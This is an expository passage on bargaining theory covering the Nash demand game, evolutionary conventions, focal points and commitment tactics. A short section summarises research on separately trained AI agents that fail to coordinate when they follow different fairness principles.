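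Van Essen built a simpler model in which Carlsson's conclusion holds. An object is worth nothing to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and an intermediary misreports each price by a random amount of up to *z* in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If *z* = 10, the seller asks for 43.7 and the buyer bids 56.3, so each demands 43.7 of the 100. They still fail to trade about 7% of the time. If *z* = 1, each demands about 49 and they fail to trade less than 0.1% of the time.

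Players who might make errors ask for less than half, because an error can turn compatible demands into incompatible ones. Players in the smoothed game ask for more than half, because smoothing makes the outcome uncertain only when demands total more than 100, and they lose nothing by raising their demands to that total or slightly above it. Both models lead to 50–50 in the end, but errors do not eliminate breakdown equilibria. If the seller asks far too much and the buyer offers far too little, neither can make trade profitable by changing only their own price.

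*The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2000) models mistakes differently, letting players choose any demand but making them choose better ones more often. A player who asks for slightly too much can lose everything, while one who asks for slightly too little loses only the difference, so players favour modest demands. In the computed examples, demands concentrate around the Nash solution as both players' mistakes become rarer at the same rate, but the paper does not prove that this always happens. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) found that models of evolution in large populations can also select a division, though not always Nash's.

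### When players are unsure of each other

A player who never makes mistakes may still be unsure what the other will demand. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) represents this doubt by a probability distribution around the other player's actual demand. Each player chooses the best demand given that distribution. The paper then examines which division remains as the doubt shrinks to zero.

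If both players are equally unsure about what the other will demand, the division is 50–50. Otherwise, the less uncertain player gets more. The later article on the same model, *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in the Nash demand game* (Argenton, Andersson and Weibull, 2018), relates the unequal divisions to the asymmetric Nash solutions.

The division can depend heavily on how accurately each player predicts the other's demand. Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, and each player's belief about the other's demand follows a normal distribution centred on the actual demand. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 unit, both players demand about 49. If the first player's standard deviation is 3 units and the second player's remains at 1, they demand about 9 and 88. The first player leaves a wide margin to avoid a clash, and the second player, who can predict the first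 player's demand more accurately, takes most of what is left. If both standard deviations shrink while staying in a ratio of 3 to 1, the second player's share approaches 100.

This makes the prediction hard to use. Nobody would expect a difference of 2 units in the accuracy of two people's guesses to turn an equal division into 9 and 88. The result also depends on the exact shape of the distributions, which an observer would struggle to measure. Andersson and colleagues show that suitable beliefs can support any division of the whole 100, including 100–0, and that no division is robust to every kind of uncertainty they allow. Their model predicts a particular division only if we know how the two players' doubts compare.

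### When toughness raises the risk of breakdown

Rasmusen makes the risk of breakdown part of the game. The players choose how tough to be instead of naming shares. A tougher player gets a larger share if they agree, but toughness on either side makes agreement less likely.

In the simplest example, the players choose toughness levels *t*₁ and *t*₂. Bargaining breaks down with probability (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/12, up to a maximum of 1. If it succeeds, the first player gets the fraction *t*₁/(*t*₁ + *t*₂) of the total, so the first player's expected payoff, as a fraction of the total, is

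*t*₁/(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − *t*₁/12.

The first-order conditions are *t*₂/(*t*₁ + *t*₂)² = 1/12 for the first player and *t*₁/(*t*₁ + *t*₂)² = 1/12 for the second, which give *t*₁ = *t*₂ = 3. When the players agree, they divide the total equally, but they fail to agree half the time, so each expects only a quarter of it.

As in the smoothed game, the split is equal because a player with a larger share loses more when bargaining breaks down, and so has less reason to be tough. Rasmusen proves that the equal split is the only equilibrium for a wide range of functions relating toughness to shares and the chance of breakdown, provided the functions are symmetric between the players.

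The rate of breakdown is much less certain. When Rasmusen replaces the breakdown probability with its square, the equilibrium rate falls from 50% to 33%. With the fifth power it falls to 17%, and with higher powers it approaches zero, but the players always divide the total equally. Other functions bring the rate close to 100%. So the model can explain why well-informed players risk breakdown, but predicting how often it will happen requires separate evidence about how toughness affects the talks.

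The split becomes unequal if one player can be tough with less danger of ruining the deal, or if one is more afraid of risk. In one numerical example, a distinctly risk-averse player chooses a toughness of 2.33, an almost risk-neutral opponent chooses 2.95, and the risk-averse player gets 44% of the total if they agree. Nash's axioms also give the more cautious player less, but in this model that player faces an actual risk of breakdown.

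Rasmusen also considers talks that resume after each breakdown. The players then lose time instead of the whole total, which makes them tougher. If each round of delay reduces an agreement's value by about 9% for both, each chooses a toughness of about 4.6 and they fail to agree in about 77% of rounds. They eventually divide the money equally, but the delays reduce the value of each player's half to about 38% of the original total.

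## How do conventions prevent clashes, and what happens when conventions differ?

Two people who cannot work out which division is rational can still avoid a clash if each knows which division the other expects. This shared expectation can come from something they both notice, or from how people around them have bargained before.

### Focal points

Suppose two neighbours must divide 100 hectares of land. A river crosses it, leaving 60 hectares on the north bank and 40 on the south. Each writes down an area without consulting the other, and neither gets any land if the areas total more than 100. The northern neighbour may well ask for 60 and the southern one for 40. Each only has to notice the river, expect the other to notice it, and expect the other to reason the same way, even if neither thinks the split is fair.

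The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for an outcome that people can converge on because it stands out. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats most conflicts as bargaining situations, where what one side can achieve depends on what the other decides. Each side therefore has to anticipate the other's behaviour, and a focal point gives both the same expectation. The river changes nobody's payoffs, and a 50–50 or 70–30 split would also be an equilibrium.

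An unequal focal point works only if the players also agree on who gets the larger share. Without the river, or if both neighbours lived to the north, they would not know which of them should ask for 60 in a 60–40 split. An equal split avoids this problem. But several divisions can stand out at once, as two did in Roth's lottery experiments.

### How demands spread through a population

Conventions can also arise among people who never think about each other's expectations. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled a large population whose members meet in random pairs to divide a sum. Each person has a fixed demand of a third, a half or two-thirds of the total.

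The mix of demands changes over time according to a rule called the replicator dynamics, which Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, set out as follows. The fraction of people who make a demand in the next generation equals the present fraction multiplied by

(average payoff of that demand) / (average payoff in the population).

Demands that earn more than average spread. Among animals, this happens because successful ones have more offspring, and among people it could happen because they imitate those who succeed.

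Let *m* be the fraction of people who demand a third and *g* the fraction who demand two-thirds. The average payoffs, as fractions of the total, are:

- 1/3 for demanding a third, which is compatible with every other demand;
- (1 − *g*)/2 for demanding half, which fails only against two-thirds;
- 2*m*/3 for demanding two-thirds, which succeeds only against a third.

If equal numbers of people demand a third, half and two-thirds, the first two groups earn 1/3 on average and the last earns 2/9. In the next generation, the groups make up 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the population. One generation later, the figures are 38%, 43% and 19%. The group demanding half keeps growing until it includes everyone.

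A population in which everyone demands half is stable. A newcomer who demands a third gets a third while everyone else gets half, and a newcomer who demands two-thirds gets nothing, so neither demand spreads.

An even mix of people who demand a third and people who demand two-thirds is also stable. This is the mixed equilibrium for these two demands, although nobody randomises, and both demands earn 1/3 on average. If those who demand two-thirds grow to 51% of the population, their average falls to about 0.327 and their number shrinks again. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against those who demand a third and averages 1/4, so equal division cannot spread.

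In this state, two greedy players clash in a quarter of all meetings. In another quarter, two modest players leave a third of the total unclaimed. The model explains how a population could settle on the right mixture without anyone aiming for it.

The starting point determines which state the population reaches. If 40% demand a third, 10% demand half and 50% demand two-thirds, the population has too many greedy players for equal division to succeed and moves to the even mix.

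Alexander and Skyrms ran 100,000 simulations of a finer-grained version of the game, in which players divide ten dimes. Each run started from a random mix of demands. The clash rates in the table follow from the formula for mixed equilibria.

| Final state | Simulations | Meetings that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 0% |
| Demands of 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 11% |
| Demands of 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 33% |
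| Demands of 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 56% |
| Demands of 1 and 9 | 38 | 79% |

Other versions, which divide the total into larger or smaller units, reached equal division in 57% to 63% of runs. These figures measure what share of starting mixes leads to each state. They would be probabilities for real societies only if every starting mix were equally likely, and nothing in the model supports that. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* also objects that the results are very different if the dispositions have a genetic basis, though this is less of a problem if people acquire their demands by imitation.

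People are much more likely to settle on equal division when they bargain with neighbours instead of strangers. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played against the eight players around them and then copied the most successful one. Everyone ended up demanding half in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When the players instead faced eight randomly chosen opponents in each generation, the figure fell to about 70%, so the fixed neighbourhoods caused the improvement, not the rule of copying the best.

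A cluster of people who demand 5 grows because players at its edge earn less than those inside and copy their demand. A player just outside the cluster who demands 6 clashes with three neighbours inside it and can earn at most 30 in total from the other five. The nearest players who demand 5 earn 35, and those deeper in the cluster earn 40, because they mostly meet each other.

### Learning from past bargains

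H. Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) gives players some memory and a limited ability to reason, whereas Skyrms's players do not learn from their opponents' behaviour. Young's model has two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, one landlord and one tenant play the demand game. Each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and makes the best response to it. Occasionally a player errs and makes an arbitrary demand.

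Without errors, a convention would last forever. If landlords have always demanded 60 and tenants 40, any sample of past demands gives the next pair a reason to do the same. But enough errors in a short time can change what people expect.

Suppose that mistaken demands of 61 by landlords make up a fraction *q* of a tenant's sample. The tenant can ask for 39, which is safe, or for 40, which earns 40(1 − *q*) on average. Asking for 39 is better if *q* exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. If some tenants instead mistakenly demand 41, then by the same calculation a landlord lowers the demand from 60 to 59 when these errors exceed 1/60 of the landlord's sample, or about 1.7%. It therefore takes fewer errors to move the convention to 59–41 than to 61–39.

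At 50–50, either side gives way when 2% of the sampled opponents ask for more than their share. At any other division, the side with the larger share gives way at a lower percentage, because one unit is a smaller proportion of what it has, so the equal split is the hardest convention to upset. Mistakenly low demands matter little, since a tenant would raise a demand from 40 to 41 only if nearly 98% of the sampled landlords had asked for 59 or less.

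If tenants are cautious, with utility equal to the square root of money, the two thresholds are equal at about 67–33, where conceding one unit reduces either side's utility by about 1.5%. The same condition identified the Nash bargaining solution earlier. Young proved that as errors become rarer, the populations spend almost all of their time at or near that solution, even though nobody in the model knows Nash's axioms or tries to maximise the Nash product.

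The result changes if one side is better informed. Suppose that both sides' utility equals money, but landlords sample 300 past demands and tenants only 200. At 50–50, a landlord gives way after more than six errors in the sample and a tenant after more than four. The thresholds are equal at 60–40, where each side needs more than five. The side that samples more past demands therefore gets the larger share. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some people anticipate how the other side will respond to past play, and found that the Nash solution survives if everyone is equally informed.

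The main problem with Young's explanation is how long the process it describes would take. Alexander and Skyrms consider a single population of 10,000 in which two-thirds demand 4 dimes and one-third demand 6. To reach equal division, 1,334 of the players who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time. Even if one in ten of them experimented each period, only about 333 would do so together on average. Alexander and Skyrms are dissatisfied with "an explanation that lives at infinity", and it seems to offer little help in predicting what two particular people will demand.

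### Which errors do people make?

Young assumes that every error is equally likely, however much it lowers a person's payoff. *Positive feedback in coordination games* instead uses the logit rule, under which people make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. In the long run this rule also selects the Nash solution.

The outcome changes if people err only in their own favour, by trying demands that would benefit them if they became the convention. In the earlier example, the first player's utility equals money, and the cautious second player's utility, on a scale from 0 to 100, is ten times the square root of money. The Nash solution gives the first player 66.7 units of money. With errors only in people's own favour, the first player gets about 64.7. The two players would have equal utilities if the first player got 61.8.

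To see why, suppose that the convention is the Nash solution. The same fraction of either population would have to demand too much in order to move the convention by one step. But such an error costs a member of the first population 66.7 units of utility and a member of the second only 57.7, so people in the second population make it more often. They push the convention in their favour until

*u* × (Δ*v*/*v*) = *v* × (Δ*u*/*u*),

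where *u* and *v* are the utilities of the first and second player and Δ*u* and Δ*v* are the amounts by which one more step would change them. Each side of the equation multiplies the cost of an error by the fraction of people who must make it. Under the ordinary logit rule, people also mistakenly ask for slightly too little. This costs them almost nothing, and these cheap errors bring the convention back to the Nash solution.

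Some evidence suggests that people's errors are self-serving. The same paper cites an experiment by Lim and Neary in which people departed from their best response about 21% of the time when that response led to the outcome they liked less, but 2% when it led to the one they preferred. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports experiments that also support this and suggests that equal utilities are the most likely long-run norm. That prediction concerns a related game in which players get nothing unless their demands match exactly. Predictions of this kind also require measuring the two players' utilities on a common scale, which Nash's theory was designed to avoid.

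### Labels and unequal conventions

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, used simulations to study what happens before behavior settles into its long-run pattern. Their players can demand 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each player remembers recent opponents' demands and usually makes the best response to them, but sometimes chooses at random.

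In some runs with 100 players, nearly everyone soon demanded 50. In another, the players fell into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which people demand either 30 or 70. Players who have met only these two demands never ask for 50, because 70 succeeds against the same opponents and yields more. Each player received about a quarter of the total on average, half of what equal division would have given. This state lasted for more than a billion periods. Even ten players who remembered 13 opponents and chose at random 10% of the time took more than 100,000 periods on average to reach equal division. The waiting time grew exponentially with the number of players and the length of their memory.

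Axtell and colleagues then gave each player one of two visible labels, dark or light. The labels were unrelated to ability or preferences, but players could remember how opponents with each label had behaved. After 225 periods of one run, players divided equally with members of their own group, but dark players demanded 70 from light players, who demanded 30. This unequal convention began with chance events early in the run. Once light players had met many dark players who made high demands, their best response was to ask for little, which gave dark players a reason to keep demanding 70.

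Such a convention prevents clashes as well as equal division does. In Skyrms's model, people cannot tell who should yield when they meet, so a population that mixes high and low demands keeps clashing. Labels solve this problem to one group's disadvantage, though not always completely. In another run, members of the dominant group divided equally among themselves, while members of the other group yielded to the dominant group and kept clashing with each other.

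In theory, equal division both within and between groups is again the most stable state in the very long run. But populations left the unequal states so rarely that Axtell and colleagues could not measure how long it takes to reach equal division. The simulations show that class differences can arise by accident among people who start out equal, but not that actual classes arose this way. Axtell and colleagues acknowledge that coercion can also create classes.

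### When two conventions meet

A convention prevents clashes only between people who share it. Suppose sellers get 60 out of every 100 in one city and buyers get 60 in another. Trades within each city succeed. But if a seller from the first city meets a buyer from the second, both demand 60 and the deal fails. If a seller from the second city meets a buyer from the first, both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. If the cities are the same size and everyone trades at random across both, a quarter of meetings end in a clash, although each person makes a demand that has always succeeded before.

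Experience does not immediately solve the problem. A buyer or seller in the combined market who asks for 60 succeeds half the time and earns 30 on average, while one who asks for 40 always gets it. If everyone learns this and switches to 40, clashes end but every pair leaves 20 unclaimed, which gives both sides a reason to ask for 60 again.

People can also clash because they apply different principles of fairness. In Roth's lottery example, someone who believes in equal tickets demands 50 of the 100 tickets, and someone with the smaller prize who believes in equal expected winnings demands 80. These demands exceed the total, so both people get nothing even though each is willing to follow a fair rule.

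Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem in AI agents that learn by trial and error. They considered cases such as two companies separately training systems to negotiate for them without agreeing on which principle the systems should follow. One of their test games resembles the demand game. Two agents repeatedly choose between options B and S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

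Several reasonable principles lead to different choices in this game. Choosing B maximises the total payoff, which is 5 instead of 4. Choosing S is best for the worse-off agent. Tossing a coin that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and maximises the product of their average payoffs, as the Nash solution requires. In a symmetric game, every principle that treats the players impartially leads to the same fair coin toss.

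Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In games with several ways, they did somewhat worse even if they had learned to follow the same principle, and much worse if they had learned different ones. In a more complex game, in which agents collect coins on a grid, differing conventions also led to conflict, because some agents mistook their partner's version of fairness for cheating and punished it.

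Agents may do better if they can learn about each other while they play. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022), simulated agents played the demand game repeatedly, predicted each other's behaviour from past demands, and learned to coordinate. However, their rewards depended partly on how much of the available money the two demands used together, so the result does not show that agents interested only in their own share would learn to coordinate.

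Stastny and colleagues tried a different remedy, giving each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If an agent found the other following a different principle from its own set, it chose again from that set, and it punished only behaviour that fitted none of its principles. In the simpler game, coordination now failed only between agents whose sets had no principle in common. These agents had considerable advantages, since each knew the other's payoffs exactly and the researchers had chosen the possible principles beforehand.

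Flexibility also has a disadvantage. When an agent that accepts two principles meets one that accepts only its own favourite, they follow the inflexible agent's favourite. The flexible agent still does better than if the two had failed to coordinate, but its owner would have got more by sending an inflexible agent to meet a flexible one. If both owners send inflexible agents for this reason, the agents may again have no principle in common.

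## Why would well-informed parties commit to demands that clash?

A commitment is a step that makes it damaging or impossible to retreat from a demand. One way to commit is to send an inflexible agent, a tactic that Schelling analysed in "An Essay on Bargaining", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. If one party visibly cannot retreat, the other must yield or lose the deal, so both have a reason to commit first. If both succeed in committing, their demands clash, even though each knows exactly what the other wants.

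Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would accept $16,000. The buyer can announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

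The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse, which is why Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". He compared the tactic to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which recognizes that one driver may lose the power to prevent an accident before the other does. If a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, only the other driver can still avoid the crash. Similarly, once a bargainer is committed to a demand, only the opponent can still prevent a breakdown.

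### What makes a commitment credible?

A commitment works only if the other party sees it and believes that the committed party would rather lose the deal than retreat. Many promises fail this test. Even the buyer's bet can be undone if the seller offers the third party a small sum to cancel it. If the third party refuses, the seller can sell for $16,000 and the third party gets nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, since the seller would have to find and pay all of them.

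Reputation often binds a party to its demand more strongly. Before wage talks, union leaders may tell their members that the employer can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. If the employer then offers $1.60, the leaders cannot accept without risking their positions. This commitment depends on publicity, because the leaders can back down without harming their reputations if nobody outside the room learns what the union first demanded or what it finally accepted. A party without such an audience may therefore insist on secret talks.

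Other negotiations can have the same effect. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it against the rest, while an employer with a single plant cannot say the same. Attaching a demand to a principle also helps. A commitment to an odd figure such as $2.07 is hard to believe, because $2.06 would be almost as good. A union can instead commit to matching the cost of living and calculate the figure from that. Governments and companies can also bargain through representatives whose instructions are hard to change.

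The opponent can sometimes weaken a party's commitment. If a union has sworn to accept nothing less than a pay rise in line with productivity, the employer can point out that productivity has several meanings, which lets the union concede without breaking its word. Schelling noted that neither side can usually be sure how strong a commitment is. Later theorists built their models around this uncertainty.

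### When both sides try at once

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If two people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins. If they bargain by letter, each offer becomes binding when the sender signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. As in the Nash demand game, both may commit to incompatible demands before either learns of the other's, and then there is no sale.

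Schelling expected this danger to discourage some people from committing. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) found conditions in which it discourages nobody.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Two players are dividing 100, and each can either try to commit to demanding all of it or stay flexible. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one player is committed, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If neither is committed, they get 50 each. If both are committed, they get nothing.

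Let *q* = 0.8, and suppose the other player tries to commit. A player who stays flexible gets 50 if the other's attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds, which is 10 on average. A player who also tries gets 100 if only the other fails and 50 if both fail:

0.8 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 18.

If the other player stays flexible, staying flexible too yields 50, while trying to commit yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. Trying is better in both cases, so both players try. There is a 64% chance (0.8²) that both succeed and bargaining breaks down. Each player's expected payoff is 18, compared with 50 if neither had tried.

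The same holds for any *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Trying adds 50*q*(1 − *q*) to a player's average payoff if the other player tries and 50*q* if the other does not. Trying is therefore the better choice in both cases as long as an attempt costs less than 50*q*(1 − *q*), the smaller gain.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of breakdown | Each player's expected payoff, before costs | Cost below which trying is always better |
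|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 48 | 8 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 64% | 18 | 8 |
| 95% | 90% | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The players in this example have the same information. Both know the amount available, what each of them wants and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Neither knows beforehand which attempts will succeed.

### How much depends on the simplifications?

In the simplified version, players can commit only to demanding the whole 100. Ellingsen and Miettinen let the players choose what to demand and show that they choose to demand everything.

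Both players committing to 50 is not an equilibrium if commitment has even a small cost. A flexible player who faces a demand of 50 gets 50 whether or not the other's attempt to commit succeeds, so that player has no reason to pay for a commitment. Once that player stays flexible, the other does better by demanding 100. Other compatible pairs of commitments fail for the same reason, because at least one player is demanding 50 or less and would rather save the cost.

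Even a tiny cost matters here. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume a low positive cost and only limited reasoning by the players. Each player rules out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other does, expects the other to do the same, and repeats this with the remaining strategies. If attempts can fail, only one outcome survives, and breakdown occurs with probability *q*². They get similar results without a cost if players also rule out strategies that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better.

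The result also doesn't depend on an equal split between flexible players. Suppose one player would get 90 when neither is committed. With *q* = 0.8, this player still gains 1.6 on average by trying to commit when the opponent also tries, so they would make the attempt if it cost less than 1.6.

The possibility of failure matters much more. If attempts always succeed, a player whose opponent is going to commit gets nothing either way and may as well save the cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three outcomes in this case. In two of them one player gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of breakdown. In the simplified version, if an attempt costs 1, each player in the third outcome tries to commit with probability 98%. Staying flexible then yields 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average, and trying yields 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. Both players try, and get nothing, about 96% of the time.

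In *Disagreement and Authority*, an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that when commitments are certain to hold, players cannot reach efficient compromises even if they can pay each other. The only alternative to costly conflict is then a relationship in which one side has nearly all the authority.

If the stronger party's commitment fails 1% of the time, the weaker party can also gain from trying to commit, provided that trying takes little enough effort. Both then try, and negotiations break down about 98% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes these mutual attempts as a danger when players can commit only before negotiations begin.

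### When holding firm is a choice

In the 2008 model, a player holds firm or backs down at random. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, the first formal treatment of Schelling's idea, lets the players decide. Two people make demands without knowing how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands clash, each learns their own loss and then decides whether to hold firm or accept the other's offer. In the version that Crawford could solve, the loss is either zero or so large that backing down is never worthwhile.

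*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces Crawford's results in a slightly simpler game. If only one player retreats, the other gets their full demand. If both retreat, each gets what the other offered plus half of the remainder.

Suppose each player has a 20% chance of a prohibitive cost, and both are expected to demand 50. The first player considers asking for 60. After the clash, anyone with no cost of retreating does best to retreat. The first player's average payoff has two parts:

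- With probability 0.2 the first player cannot retreat, and gets 60 if the second player retreats, which is 48 on average.
- With probability 0.8 the first player retreats, and gets 50 if the second player holds firm or 55 if both retreat, which is 54 on average.

Together these give 52.8, more than the 50 from a safe agreement, so the equal split is not an equilibrium. Dutta proves that whenever the chance of a prohibitive cost is between zero and one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. The players take the risk because it is small, with only a 4% chance of losing everything in this example.

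If each player has an 80% chance of being unable to back down, asking for 60 instead of 50 yields only about 20 on average, so the equal split is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, both players demand 90 and bargaining breaks down 64% of the time. In the 2008 model, breakdown at this rate is the only equilibrium outcome.

### When a greedy demand stiffens the opponent

Dutta then changes two of Crawford's assumptions. The first is that how much each player would lose by retreating stays private. Politicians who retreat from a public demand often anger their supporters, and polls and rallies soon show everyone how much they would lose by doing so. Dutta's example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would support. Hazare then attracted huge crowds, which meant he would lose a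 great deal by retreating, and the government backed down.

Bargaining can still break down when the costs are public. If the cost can only be zero or prohibitive, Dutta finds equilibria with breakdown even when both players know they will face the same cost. The results change when the cost can also take any value in between and each player learns both costs with a slight error.

Suppose the first player has demanded 60 out of 100 and the second 50, and either would lose 10 by retreating. The first player would get 40 by accepting the second's offer, and the second would get 30 by accepting the first's. Each would rather retreat than get nothing, but would prefer the other to retreat. If both hold firm, the first player gives up 40 and the second only 30. Because the first player has more to lose, the slight doubt about the size of the loss from retreating leads both to expect the first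 player to retreat.

At a cost of 45, the first player could still get 5 by retreating, while the second would get less than nothing and so holds firm. At a cost above 50, neither retreats. The player who demanded more therefore never gets that amount. When demands clash, each player would rather have been the more modest one, so no pair of clashing demands is an equilibrium. Dutta proves this for every continuous distribution of the shared cost that he considers.

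If the two players' costs are independent, a greedy player can be lucky and face a high cost while the opponent faces a low one. There is still no breakdown in equilibrium if the costs tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution. If low costs are more common than that, the proof does not apply and breakdown remains possible. The result also requires that the players make small errors in learning the costs. Dutta gives an example of breakdown when both players observe a continuous shared cost exactly.

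Dutta's model differs from Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model in how a demand affects the opponent. In the 2008 model, asking for 100 instead of 60 does not change the chance that the opponent holds firm. In Dutta's model, a demand for 100 leaves the opponent with nothing if they concede, which strengthens the opponent's own commitment and gives the first party an added reason to ask for less.

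Dutta objects that the 2008 model sometimes forces a player to back down whatever the opponent does. Something that could force a player to hold firm is easy to imagine, but something that would force both to give way at once is much harder to imagine. If one player is about to retreat, the other would rather hold firm.

The assumption makes more sense if a commitment fails for outside reasons, such as a court declaring a pledge void, because the size of the parties' demands doesn't influence the court. The parties then go back to ordinary bargaining. Dutta's model better suits a leader who can retreat at any time by accepting political damage. Uncertainty matters in both cases. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, point out that if everyone knows what each player would lose by retreating, and each player decides whether to accept that loss, theory predicts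 an efficient agreement, and commitments typically affect only who gets how much.

### An opponent who may give in at once

A player may also demand a lot because the opponent might be easily intimidated. Kambe (2013), in *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining*, studies players who may be "chickens", who yield as soon as demands clash. If nobody yields, both sides pay a cost to begin formal bargaining, where the lower demand determines the division.

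Suppose that two players are dividing 100, formal bargaining costs each of them 5, and the player who makes the first demand has a 20% chance of being a "chicken" who would accept any offer. In equilibrium, the first player demands 55.6. The second could settle at once for 44.4 but demands 100 instead. If the first player is a chicken, the second gets everything. Otherwise, the second gets 44.4 through formal bargaining, minus the cost of 5. The second player therefore gets 51.6 on average, which is more than the 44.4 from settling.

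It matters a great deal whether the players make their demands in turn or simultaneously. If they move in turn and only the second player might be a chicken, with a probability below one half, the demands are 52.5 and 47.5, the same as if there were no chickens. A first player who asked for more would get it from a chicken, but a second player who was not a chicken would respond with a slightly lower demand, which would then determine the division. If the demands are simultaneous, the second player cannot respond to the first, and the demands clash again.

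These clashes are much less harmful than those in the 2008 model, because the players lose 10 between them instead of 100. Kambe notes that in Nash's original game, where a clash destroys everything, a modest chance of meeting a chicken need not lead to incompatible demands. His model therefore explains why bargainers open with demands they expect the other side to refuse, but not why they would walk away with nothing.

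### Negotiations that continue

In most of these models, talks end for good when both sides commit to incompatible demands, but a strike or a blockade usually ends with a settlement. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, let commitments wear off at random times and let players who have lost theirs make new ones. Both players start with incompatible commitments and agree once one has worn off. Until then they are in a war of attrition, in which each side endures the delay in the hope of outlasting the other. This delay replaces the total breakdown of the 2008 model. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster. On average, a player gets more by being more patient, more strongly committed or less afraid of risk.

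*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2021) models players who can make new demands after every failure to agree, with a known penalty for backing down that rises with the amount conceded. Dutta assumes that players who know each other well would not follow a plan if both preferred another that they would adopt in the same situation at a different time. Under this assumption, they agree immediately. Other players may delay, starting with extreme demands and softening them over time.

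In Dutta's model, a heavy penalty for backing down is still an advantage. Suppose two equally patient players never delay, and the penalty for each unit conceded is 1 unit for the first player and 2 for the second. The second player must get between 50 and 75 of the 100 units. If the penalties are 10 and 20, the range narrows to between 64.5 and 67.7. As both penalties grow in the same ratio, the second player's share approaches two-thirds. The penalties therefore determine the division, even though neither player incurs them.

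### When everyone must agree

Commitments can do more damage in a larger group. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) study legislators who divide a surplus over repeated rounds of proposals and votes. At the start of each round, each legislator can declare a minimum share and promise to vote against any proposal that gives them less. Each commitment then fails with a fixed probability before the bargaining starts, as Miettinen and Vanberg explain in a 2025 version limited to unanimous decisions.

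If decisions must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes some of the surplus. Efficient equilibria exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to hold. Under any majority rule, including one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. A majority can reach a deal without a member who has committed to a large demand, so a member who commits may be left out. Under unanimity, members don't face this risk because every vote is necessary. Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that a unanimity rule is especially damaging when there are many legislators and long intervals between sessions.

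### Do people commit this aggressively?

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments with 288 students in Jena, Germany, who bargained in pairs over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If the responder refused the proposer's offer, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. The experiment had three versions, each with different participants:

- In the first, nobody could commit, so the pair played an ordinary ultimatum game.
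- In the second, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer.
- In the third, both could commit at the same time. If their commitments clashed, the bargaining failed. If the commitments were compatible, the proposer could still offer any division that respected both.

All commitments were irrevocable and certain to hold. In theory, the responder should commit to 10 euros, which leaves the proposer 2 euros, the same as if they failed to agree. In the third version, the proposer should stay flexible, because a flexible proposer can see the responder's commitment and adjust the offer to it, while a commitment made beforehand may clash with it.

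The students behaved very differently. Responders committed to about 6.4 euros on average across the second and third versions, and nobody committed to 10. In the third version, where proposers also committed, nearly everyone on both sides committed to 5 or 6 euros in the later rounds, and clashes became very rare. By the final round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely in the second version than in the ultimatum game, and about 26 points more likely in the third. Responders earned an estimated 6 euros in both versions, compared with 3.6 in the ultimatum game.

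So the opportunity to commit helped people agree. The students seem to have used their commitments to protect an equal split, and the 16 rounds gave them time to learn that others did the same. Chlaß and Miettinen think the results are most consistent with a wish to return kind or unkind treatment and a concern that both sides should have similar opportunities.

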